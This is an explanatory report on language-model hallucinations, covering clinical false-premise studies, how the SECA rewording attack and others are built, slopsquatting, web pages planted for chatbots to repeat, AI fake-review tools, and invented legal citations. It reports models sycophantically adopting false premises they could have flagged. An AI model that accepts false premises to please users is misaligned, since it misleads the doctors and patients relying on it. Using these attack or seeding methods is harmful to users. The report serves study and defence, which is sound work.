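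The team created 300 simulated patient histories, or vignettes, which physicians validated. Each contained one invented detail: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. The vignettes came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six language models answered under three conditions (standard settings, a cautionary prompt, and temperature 0), producing 5,400 outputs (300 × 6 × 3). The caution was a single line, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 it picks the most probable one.

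According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or didn't mention the detail. The last criterion is generous, because an answer that doesn't mention the test won't alert a doctor who has misread a lab report to the mistake.

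These hallucinations are factuality errors but not faithfulness errors, because the answer agrees with a false prompt. Their cause is also unusually clear, since a model is very unlikely to mention a newly invented disease on its own. The experiment therefore needed no control group to show that the prompt was responsible.

### What the caution changed

Across the six models, the rate under standard settings ranged from 53% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to more than 80% for Distilled-DeepSeek. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025). The table gives the percentage of answers that adopted the invented detail.

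| Model | Standard settings | With caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 23 |
| GPT-5 (later test) | 65 | 7.67 |

Eyal Klang, a senior author of the first study, said the caution had cut errors "nearly in half". GPT-4o's errors fell by more than that, but the average across the six models fell by only a third. Setting the temperature to 0 brought no significant improvement. This may be because the invented detail makes a false explanation the most probable continuation, which temperature 0 selects more consistently. Short vignettes produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

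GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the caution in the prompt and much better with it. It could probably recognise many of the invented details as suspect, but didn't act on this until prompted to. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* supports this reading. It reports that models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed.

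A larger study from Mount Sinai tested whether models would pass on false advice in realistic documents. The researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries, and used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios. They varied the wording from neutral to emotional or leading, and sent more than a million prompts to nine models. One altered summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this advice, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, and Klang concluded that how a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct.

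### How much harm a hallucination rate measures

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, in May and June 2026. Forty-five questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent bracket system listed among real ones. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination, but only 13% contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the others involved references that an automatic search couldn't verify.

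The 13% figure is also hard to interpret because its denominator includes answers to the 55 questions that contained no invention, and the scoring rules made it hard for those answers to count as clinically consequential. If all 65 consequential answers were among the 225 answers to questions with an invention, the rate for that group was 29%. Allaf and Ozcan created the severity scale themselves and describe it as exploratory. They also warn that their benchmark is a stress test, so neither percentage shows how often dentists would meet such errors in ordinary use.

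Still, the choice of measure affects how the models compare. Their overall rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of clinically consequential answers ranged only from 10% to 16%. A regulatory limit on the overall rate would mostly apply to citations.

### Searching for prompts that fail

In the clinical studies, people wrote the false premises into the prompts. Other researchers use software to search for prompts that make a model fail. *LLM Lies* (2023) treats hallucinations as adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately and slightly altered so that a neural network gets them wrong. Its "hallucination attack" searched for prompts that would make a model state nonexistent facts. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) notes that this attack requires access to the model's internals and a target answer chosen in advance, and that it produces nonsensical prompts that a filter can easily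 catch.

*The Illusionist's Prompt* instead describes an attack that exploits the linguistic nuances of ordinary-looking questions and needs no inside access. The paper reports that its prompts got past five types of method for making answers more factual. The prompts work by raising semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers disagree. A system that samples several answers might therefore detect a problem, even if it can't identify the wording as the cause.

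*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) was stricter, requiring prompts to read naturally and keep the meaning of the original question. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" might become "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" This ruled out gibberish and instructions to answer falsely, which produce falsehoods on request.

The test started from 347 multiple-choice questions for which every target model had ranked the correct option first. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and gave a hallucinated explanation for it at least once in 30 tries. Rewording raised the success rate from 48% to 80% of questions for Llama-3-3B, from 64% to 81% for Llama-3-8B and from 10% to 37% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The rewordings were generally longer than the originals and used more varied vocabulary.

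Liang and colleagues report that the rewordings almost never changed the meaning, but this result comes from the same language model that screened the rewordings during the search. Two people checked a sample of the model's judgements. When the model had judged a rewording equivalent, one person disagreed 23% of the time and the other 32%. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

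In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026), Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio adapted SECA and other methods to systems that answer from supplied documents. They reworded only the question. The adapted SECA made about a quarter of GPT-5-mini's faithful answers unfaithful on a general set of documents and on a financial one, and 70% on a third set, FaithEval. The researchers did not test large reasoning models.

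FaithEval uses deliberately false documents and counts an answer as faithful only if it follows them, so a true answer would fail. The clinical test instead penalises a model for going along with a false premise. Tests also differ in how they treat doubt. About 23% of the successful attacks on commercial models with the adapted SECA involved a refusal, a hedge or a claim that there was too little information, any of which could have passed the clinical test. A developer can't satisfy both FaithEval and the clinical test with a single rule about trusting the input, because the model has to infer whether the user wants to know what a document contains or what is true.

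### Telling a provoked error from a spontaneous one

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a positive "Tarrowby antibody test" means for a patient, and the chatbot explains the result although no such test exists. The question may have come from a doctor who misheard the name of a real test, a hospital safety team testing the chatbot, or someone who wanted an embarrassing screenshot. The answer could be the same in each case. Medical Economics lists typing errors, misheard symptoms and mistakes copied from earlier records among the innocent ways a false detail can enter a prompt.

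The prompt log is the natural place to start because it shows whether the false detail came from the user, a retrieved document or the model. It should cover the whole conversation, including the system's standing instructions and any stored information about the user, because an innocent-looking last question may follow ten leading ones. Logs of other conversations can also help establish purpose. If Dora Pellwick's rival tried 40 versions of a question before the chatbot called her a fraudster, the repetition is good evidence of purpose, though a safety tester's log might look much the same. A single prompt about the Tarrowby test is almost no evidence of what the user knew. Access is also difficult because the user may have only a screenshot, while the provider holds the logs and has an interest in blaming the user.

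Repeating a question with different wording can show whether the wording caused an error. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tests each question with and without a user's stated false belief. The difference between the two error rates measures the effect of the belief, since questions the model gets wrong either way cancel out. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* likewise starts with answers to a neutral prompt, then identifies correct diagnoses that became wrong after a misleading cue.

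The same comparison could be used in a dispute. Let $p_1$ be the error rate with the false premise and $p_0$ the rate with neutral wording. If the premise never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the share of the errors that it caused is

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}.$$

Suppose the chatbot is asked a leading question 100 times and falsely says 65 times that Pellwick went to prison. It says so only 5 times when asked the neutral question "Who is Dora Pellwick?" 100 times. The leading question therefore caused about 92% of the 65 false answers. If the neutral question had produced 50 false answers out of 100, that share would be only 23%. Even the 92% result doesn't clear the provider, because one in 20 people who asked the neutral question would still read that she had been in prison.

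Such a comparison needs many trials. If a model gives a false answer 2% of the time, 30 neutral trials have only a 45% chance of producing one, and a 95% chance takes about 150 trials. A single false answer after a suspicious prompt also doesn't prove that the prompt caused it. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the two Llama models hallucinated at least once in 30 tries on about half or more of the questions in their original wording.

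The trials must also use the same version of the model with the same settings, instructions and documents. Allaf and Ozcan set a useful example by recording the model identifiers, query dates and settings, and by stating that every question started a new conversation. They caution that temperature 0 doesn't by itself guarantee identical answers. If a provider has withdrawn the model or a web page has changed, it may be impossible to repeat the original conditions.

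Even perfect trials can show only what caused the answer. Intention has to be proved from what people did, such as their earlier attempts, messages and use of the output. Gibberish in a prompt suggests an attack, but a SECA-style rewording looks like something an ordinary user might write. When Google argued that a user had induced the false output about Robby Starbuck, it made a claim about that user's conduct as well as its own system.

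### Should providers have to resist false premises?

The argument for some duty of this kind is strong for clinical products. Providers can foresee that medical notes will contain mistakes, and adding a line of caution takes almost no effort. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that short safety reminders also reduced potentially harmful choices in a related study of 20 models, from 16.6% to 10.1%. That study tested unsafe decisions rather than invented facts, but 19 of the 20 models improved. Mass General Brigham reports that targeted training also helps. Testing is straightforward too, and the Mount Sinai team offers its invented-term method to hospitals, developers and regulators for use before a system reaches patients.

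The main objection is that a cautious model may question true information. Every vignette in the original study contained an invented detail, so the study's hallucination rate doesn't measure how often caution makes a model question a real but rare medical test. A chatbot that did this regularly would waste doctors' time, and they might start ignoring its warnings. Any required test should mix invented details with obscure real ones and report both kinds of error. Outside medicine, the duty would have to be looser, because a novelist who invents a disease wants the chatbot to treat it as real.

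Some false premises are also much more likely than others. The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* examines whether published tests resemble plausible clinical situations, and labels some of them with terms such as "intentional misrepresentation" and "workflow violation". An error copied forward from an earlier note is a fair test of a clinical assistant. The worst of hundreds of rewordings found by a search program is a poor basis for liability, even if an honest user could have written it by chance. It is more reasonable to ask a provider to keep the error rate low across the wordings users normally choose.

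A duty to test for these errors and take simple precautions is realistic, but a duty to prevent every error would be impossible to meet, because even with the caution the average error rate was 44% in the first study and almost 8% for GPT-5. Hospitals, as deployers, can add a caution to their own instructions, but the provider controls the training and the default settings, and some customers will never change the defaults. Under fault-based liability, a company that sold GPT-5 as a clinical assistant without the caution would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

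## Planted falsehoods and falsehoods made to order

Some people profit from a model's mistakes without altering the user's prompt. The best-documented example comes from programming. Programmers build software partly from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone with an email address can publish a package there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). When a chatbot writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. If a criminal has published malicious code under that name, a programmer who follows the chatbot's advice will install it.

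Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a name that Seth Larson suggested in April 2025, according to *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025). The model invents a package name by accident, which *PackMonitor* (2026) classes as a factuality error. The criminal then registers a package under that name, so the model's next mention of it is no longer false. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore also counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training cutoff.

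### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the problem. The researchers had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the programming tasks came from the question site Stack Overflow, and half were generated from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the answers and asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They compared these names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

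The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of packages that did not exist. There were 205,474 distinct invented names. The overall rate mostly reflects the 13 open-source models, which averaged 21.7%. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%.

An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if the model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore find many of the useful names by asking ordinary questions and noting which names recur. Because these names recur, a consistency check would miss them.

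Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the names against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, so the best of these models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the others. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package using one of those names could reach users of several companies' chatbots.

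An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names and rates of up to 6.1%. Part of the difference from the new figures arose because the earlier method counted many correct import names as inventions. Python programmers, for example, write "PIL" to import a package registered as Pillow. The new figures are more reliable, but they come from models that answered without looking anything up. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, also ran at its lowest reasoning setting. A coding agent that searches the registry before answering may do much better.

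### Known incidents

In early 2024 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package named huggingface-cli. He published an empty package under that name, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. Durnas adds in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the mistaken install command into the instructions for one of its public projects, so some of the downloads may have come from people following those instructions rather than a chatbot.

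Durnas works for Aikido, a company that sells protection against such attacks. A colleague there, Charlie Eriksen, found a package name that had spread without any attacker. The name, react-codeshift, combines the names of two real packages. It first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents and spread to 237 code repositories through copies of those files. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, and it still received a few downloads a day afterward, which Durnas attributes to AI agents following the instructions.

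Researchers published these packages, which were harmless. Malicious ones exist too, but it is hard to prove that their creators had chatbots in mind. The npm package unused-imports contained malware and was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Its name shortens a real package's name, so someone who misremembered the real name could type it as easily as a model could generate it. Durnas concedes that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended. The same doubt applies to the campaign described by Loupia (2026) in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*. Attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours, using plausible names of the kind that AI models invent.

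Churilov's data suggest that attackers register few of the available names. Of 2,282 names that the five models had invented, 25 were registered within about six months, and one of those packages is known to have carried malware. Churilov's list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but only one of them was registered, about the same proportion as among the unpublished names. The comparison is too small to show whether publishing such lists is safe, since it could reliably detect only an increase in the registration rate from about 1% to more than 10%. However, at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

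Attackers may also gain more from each invented name as AI assistants start to install software themselves. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers used such names to run their own code through popular assistants.

### Defences against squatted names

Checking that a package exists offers no protection once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 package recommendations from coding models. About half of the names already existed on PyPI, so a tool that checked only for existence would have approved them. The paper describes these existing packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes, which is probably too harsh on some of them, because the detector relied on suspicious-looking details and one of the flagged packages belongs to Mozilla.

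Registries can block certain names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some spelling variants as identical. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team the earlier list, the team found that these rules still left 41 of the listed names open to registration. npm blocks names that are too similar to existing ones and replaces the malware it removes with placeholders. A similarity rule could cover about half of the 104 shared names, because those differ from a real package's name by only one character. It would do little about the wider problem, since only 13% of the invented Python names in Spracklen and colleagues' study were within two characters of a real one.

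Registries also log failed installations, which shows them which nonexistent packages people try to install. They could use these logs to decide which names to block. But a leaked log would give attackers the same list, and *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* reports that someone has called such logs "toxic waste".

Durnas recommends that developers check who published a package and when, and require AI agents to ask before installing anything. Durnas also warns that download counts are a poor guide because malicious packages get downloads too.

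Model builders can reduce the errors at their source. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval lowered the average rate of hallucinated packages for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues got a larger reduction by retraining a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages. Its rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of standard programming problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Few programmers would accept that trade-off, especially since checking a package name is easier than repairing bad code.

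### Web pages written for chatbots to repeat

Slopsquatters rely on falsehoods that a model generates, but other outsiders write their own and publish them where a chatbot will find them. In 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how difficult this was by posting an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first after an imaginary contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also invented several traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping, and when the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described their careers.

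The test shows that one page can be enough to plant a falsehood when nobody else has written about the subject, but not that one page can displace an established answer. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to replace Germain as champion with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she tested still named him. Germain suspects his claim had more support because the BBC and several blogs had mentioned it by then, even though the BBC article said it was false.

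Companies have more serious reasons to do the same. Germain found AI answers that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product, and others that drew on sponsored financial advice. He also mentions research in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. Such posts are biased but not necessarily false, so the 44% figure doesn't show how common planted falsehoods are.

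The best-known political example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspected that their operators were writing for search engines and AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles.

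Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this account in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review later that year. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mainly where reliable sources had published little on the subject, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation.

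The two audits used different prompts, which explains much of the difference. NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two-thirds of its prompts invited a false answer, so 33% is a poor estimate of what an ordinary reader would see. The lower figures better reflect ordinary use, but they don't show that seeding is harmless. Germain exploited gaps in information, and an outsider can look for such gaps deliberately.

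### Faithful answers to false pages

When a chatbot repeats Germain's ranking, it makes a factuality error, because there was no contest, but not a faithfulness error, because it reports its source correctly. Under a definition that covers only departures from a source, the answer isn't a hallucination. FaithEval, which rewards answers that follow false documents, would mark it as correct.

The usual remedies work less well against planted falsehoods. Retrieval finds the false page, repeated answers will agree if the system finds that page each time, and a citation check will confirm that the page exists and supports the claim. The chatbot has to assess whether the page is credible, and its developer can help by giving more weight to sources independent of the person they praise.

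Attributing claims to their sources would also help. "Germain is the champion" is false, but "Germain's own website ranks him first", which rests on the same page, is true and lets readers see the conflict of interest.

### The Hangzhou ruling on fake recommendations

A system that produces a falsehood made to order may be working exactly as its provider planned. In May 2026 Chinese media reported a ruling by the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court against two companies that jointly ran an AI writing tool. The ruling may be older, since in August 2025 China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) described what appears to be the same case.

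An AI tool wrote posts for a large social media platform whose rules call for users to share real experiences. A user entered details such as a product's name and brand and received several hundred words written as a personal recommendation. According to eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026), the system could make up the whole experience. The platform's operator sued for unfair competition.

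The companies replied that they offered a neutral technical tool. The court disagreed, and Zhang Zongbin, an assistant judge, explained that neutral technology can still be used in a way that isn't neutral. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that the court asked, among other things, whether the tool induced users to publish content with no basis in real experience. The companies had advertised posts "in line with the tone" of that platform and sold memberships for 40 to 168 yuan, which Zhang took as evidence of a commercial motive.

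The plaintiff was neither a deceived shopper nor a person the fake posts described, so the court had to identify a legal interest that the posts harmed. It held that the platform had invested in building a collection of authentic recommendations, which China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protected as a competitive advantage. The companies had to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) in damages and, according to Leikeji, stop the infringement. The damages equal the price of roughly 600 memberships at the highest rate, so the order to stop was probably the heavier penalty.

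Reports differ on whether liability required intent. Leikeji describes a rule against deliberately developing tools to induce fake recommendations and profit from them. eHangzhou reports that the companies failed to take reasonable care in how they ran the tool and in the purpose it served. A lack of reasonable care is easier for a plaintiff to prove than intent. That standard also fits the fault-based approach that another court in the city, the Hangzhou Internet Court, applied to an accidental chatbot error, as Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains. Under either standard, the advertising was strong evidence against the companies because it included instructions to customers on where to publish the posts.

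### The Rytr order and its reversal

In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar complaint against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for "Testimonial & Review" generation. The FTC alleged that the feature turned a few generic words from the user into a detailed review, with specific claims unrelated to what the user had entered. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials. Two of the five commissioners dissented. The FTC later abandoned the complaint.

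One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, later became FTC chairman. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the date given by Alston & Bird, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order by a vote of 2–0.

The agency's reasons are in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. US law can hold a supplier liable for giving others the means to deceive the public, and the commissioners considered three situations in which this applies:

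- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material. The complaint accused Rytr only of offering a tool that customers might use to write some.
- The product is inherently deceptive. The commissioners held that Rytr's wasn't, since an honest customer could use it to draft a review and then edit the result.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint showed that some users generated huge numbers of reviews, but it didn't allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

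The original complaint had also called the service an unfair practice. The commissioners answered that the complaint hadn't shown a likely substantial injury to consumers or weighed that injury against the tool's benefits.

Their argument about knowledge is persuasive. A person can generate a thousand reviews without posting any, and the complaint left out the step where a shopper would read one. Ferguson's comparison of Rytr to makers of pencils and typewriters is much weaker, because a pencil doesn't add claims of its own. If an honest customer types "good dog shampoo" and the tool adds that the shampoo cured the dog's itching, it has supplied a falsehood the customer may never have wanted. The phrase "editable first draft" describes what a careful customer does with that output.

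The Hangzhou plaintiff had some of the evidence that the FTC lacked: fabricated recommendations on its own platform and advertising that encouraged users to post there. The comparison doesn't prove that the two countries would decide the same case differently, because no US court ruled on the Rytr complaint, which ended first in a settlement and then in a change of policy.

After the reversal, the FTC shifted its focus to the people who publish fake reviews. According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), the agency also sent companies a letter about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. The rule covers businesses that write or sell fake reviews and those that spread reviews they knew or should have known were fake.

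### What the law requires a person to know

Criminal laws against deliberate falsehood mostly predate chatbots and apply no matter which tool produced the text. They differ in the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove.

| Law | What the accused must have known or intended |
|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation (Fraud Act 2006, England and Wales) | Knew the statement was or might be untrue or misleading, acted dishonestly, and intended a gain or someone else's loss |
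| Wire fraud (US federal law) | Intended to defraud someone of money or property |
| Unauthorised access (UK Computer Misuse Act 1990) | Intended to gain access to a program or data and knew the access was unauthorised |
| False communications (UK Online Safety Act 2023) | Knew the message was false and intended it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience |
| Spreading false information (Article 291-1 of China's Criminal Law) | Made up a report of a danger, epidemic, disaster or police alert and spread it, or spread one knowing it was false |

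Computer misuse law applies to a slopsquatter whose package steals passwords. Nobody who installs a code-formatting tool agrees to hand over passwords, though a defendant might argue that the programmer authorised the access by choosing to install the package. Lanyado's empty package accessed nothing, so registering an invented name is weak evidence of a crime. Churilov declines to infer intention from registration because researchers and registries also reserve names to prevent their misuse.

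The false communications offence requires the sender to know that the message is false and to intend it to harm someone who receives it. Germain knew that his hot-dog article was false, but he didn't intend to harm anyone who read it. Suppose instead that Dora Pellwick's rival has a chatbot write a fake news story about her imprisonment, then sends it to her and her clients, knowing it is false and intending to cause her serious distress. The offence probably applies unless the rival had a reasonable excuse. If the rival's aim is to win her clients' business, the rival may also have committed fraud.

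One of the first known criminal cases over chatbot-written news came from China. In May 2023, police in Gansu province announced that they had detained a man surnamed Hong over a false report that a train crash had killed nine people. They said he had used ChatGPT to produce different versions of the story and posted them through several accounts to earn money from clicks. The police suspected him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a much broader offence than the one in Article 291-1. His detention didn't establish his guilt, but the accusation was an ordinary one, that he published the story knowing there had been no crash.

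Someone who passes on an accidental hallucination in good faith lacks that knowledge. If a chatbot tells a prospective client that Pellwick went to prison, and the client believes it and warns a colleague, the client hasn't knowingly sent a false message or acted dishonestly. That changes if the client repeats the accusation after Pellwick sends proof that it's false. Fraud law can apply earlier, because it is enough to know that a statement might be untrue. A salesman who suspects that a chatbot invented a product's safety record, and dishonestly quotes it to make a sale, can't excuse himself by saying he didn't check.

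Good faith protects businesses less under consumer law. In the US, an advertisement can be deceptive even if the company believed it, so a shop that copies a hallucinated claim into its product description may have to withdraw the claim. Defamation law and the rules of court can also penalise carelessness, so they matter more than criminal law for most accidental errors.

Proving that someone knew a report was false may be easier when he asked a chatbot to write it. Someone who writes a fake report himself may leave no record of what he knew, but a chatbot user has to type an instruction. An instruction such as "Write a news report about a train crash that never happened" is good evidence that he knew there was no crash. To prove his purpose, the prosecutor would still need to look at where he sent the report.

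## Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer who files an invented case usually believes it is real, so laws against deliberate falsehood rarely apply. Courts can still penalise the lawyer, because their own rules require lawyers to check a document before filing it. *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided on 22 June 2023, made the problem of invented citations widely known.

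### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. His lawyers filed the complaint in February 2022, although the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late, and Mata's lawyers needed legal authority for their argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

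The lawyers' research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations, records that their brief cited at least six nonexistent cases, with quotations and internal citations. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, appeared to support the argument about the deadline.

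Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They stood by the citations instead of withdrawing them, and filed what they presented as the text of the opinions. ChatGPT had also generated that text, which contained more false citations.

Castel imposed a single fine of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

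The sanction therefore rested mainly on what the lawyers did after Avianca questioned the cases. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference under US professional rules. A lawyer who unknowingly files an invented case has failed in competence and diligence. A lawyer who learns or has strong reason to suspect that the case is false, and relies on it anyway, breaches the duty of candour, which forbids knowingly making a false statement to a court. The six cases began as accidental hallucinations, and the lawyers turned them into a deception by vouching for them. In *United States v. Cohen*, by contrast, the judge did not find bad faith and imposed no sanction.

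### What the public tracker counts

*Mata* was not the first case of its kind. Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer and data scientist who runs the database, lists an April 2023 case in which a Brazilian court fined a lawyer over a filing co-written with ChatGPT. In May, an Australian court found that a man representing himself had cited nonexistent authorities.

Charlotin's database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,203 on 19 October, when Demir consulted it. Of the October total, 1,264 dated from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. Those 939 are over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so Charlotin evidently finds many decisions months after judges issue them, and the latest figures are probably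 too low.

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for rulings where AI use was only alleged. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge commented on them. It also covers citations of real authorities for things they do not support, which occur in 933 of the matters, or 42%.

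Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October came from the United States. The country has many lawsuits and its court documents are relatively easy to search, so this doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 British cases in October, but it counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Many rulings by lower British courts are never published, so Lee thinks his list may cover only a small fraction of the cases.

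The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched judgments from England and Wales for a wider category of cases, those with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. It found at least 25 in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interview transcripts into "the most tear-jerking" victim statement to get the highest sentence. The officer requested that text deliberately, so the case differs from one in which a lawyer accidentally files an AI hallucination. The Court of Appeal condemned the method but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

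According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), people without lawyers account for a larger share of invented-citation cases each year. Well-resourced lawyers also make these errors. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* describes a letter in which a partner at a large firm apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for fabricated citations. Demir notes that some of the documented cases involve judges' own orders.

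### Ayinde and the Crown prosecutor

England's leading judgment on invented citations arose from a housing dispute. Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, asked the High Court to review the London borough of Haringey's failure to give him temporary accommodation. His barrister cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers queried them, the law centre that had instructed the barrister dismissed the errors as cosmetic. Regan (2025) notes in *The insider* that there was no accepted explanation of where the cases came from.

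The barrister denied using AI. In June 2025 two senior judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and lied about it. Either would have justified contempt proceedings, which can end in prison. The judges referred her to her regulator but chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were doubts about her training and supervision. They did not need to decide whether AI had invented the cases, because both explanations involved dishonesty.

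In the second English example, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided in April 2026 to continue the prosecution of a boy accused of raping his sister when he was 11 and she was seven. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 judgment called *R v J*, which does not exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the CPS sent the boy's lawyers the written reasons on 7 October, 13 days before the High Court heard his challenge to the decision. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

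In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), a prosecutor who had cited *R v J* said that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real judgment from 2009. Lawyers for the boy in the case replied that the propositions she had attributed to *R v J* weren't in *R v JTB* either. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference. They asked whether the legal principles in her reasons were correct, wherever she had found them. The boy's lawyer accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the court rejected the lawyer's criticisms of the others.

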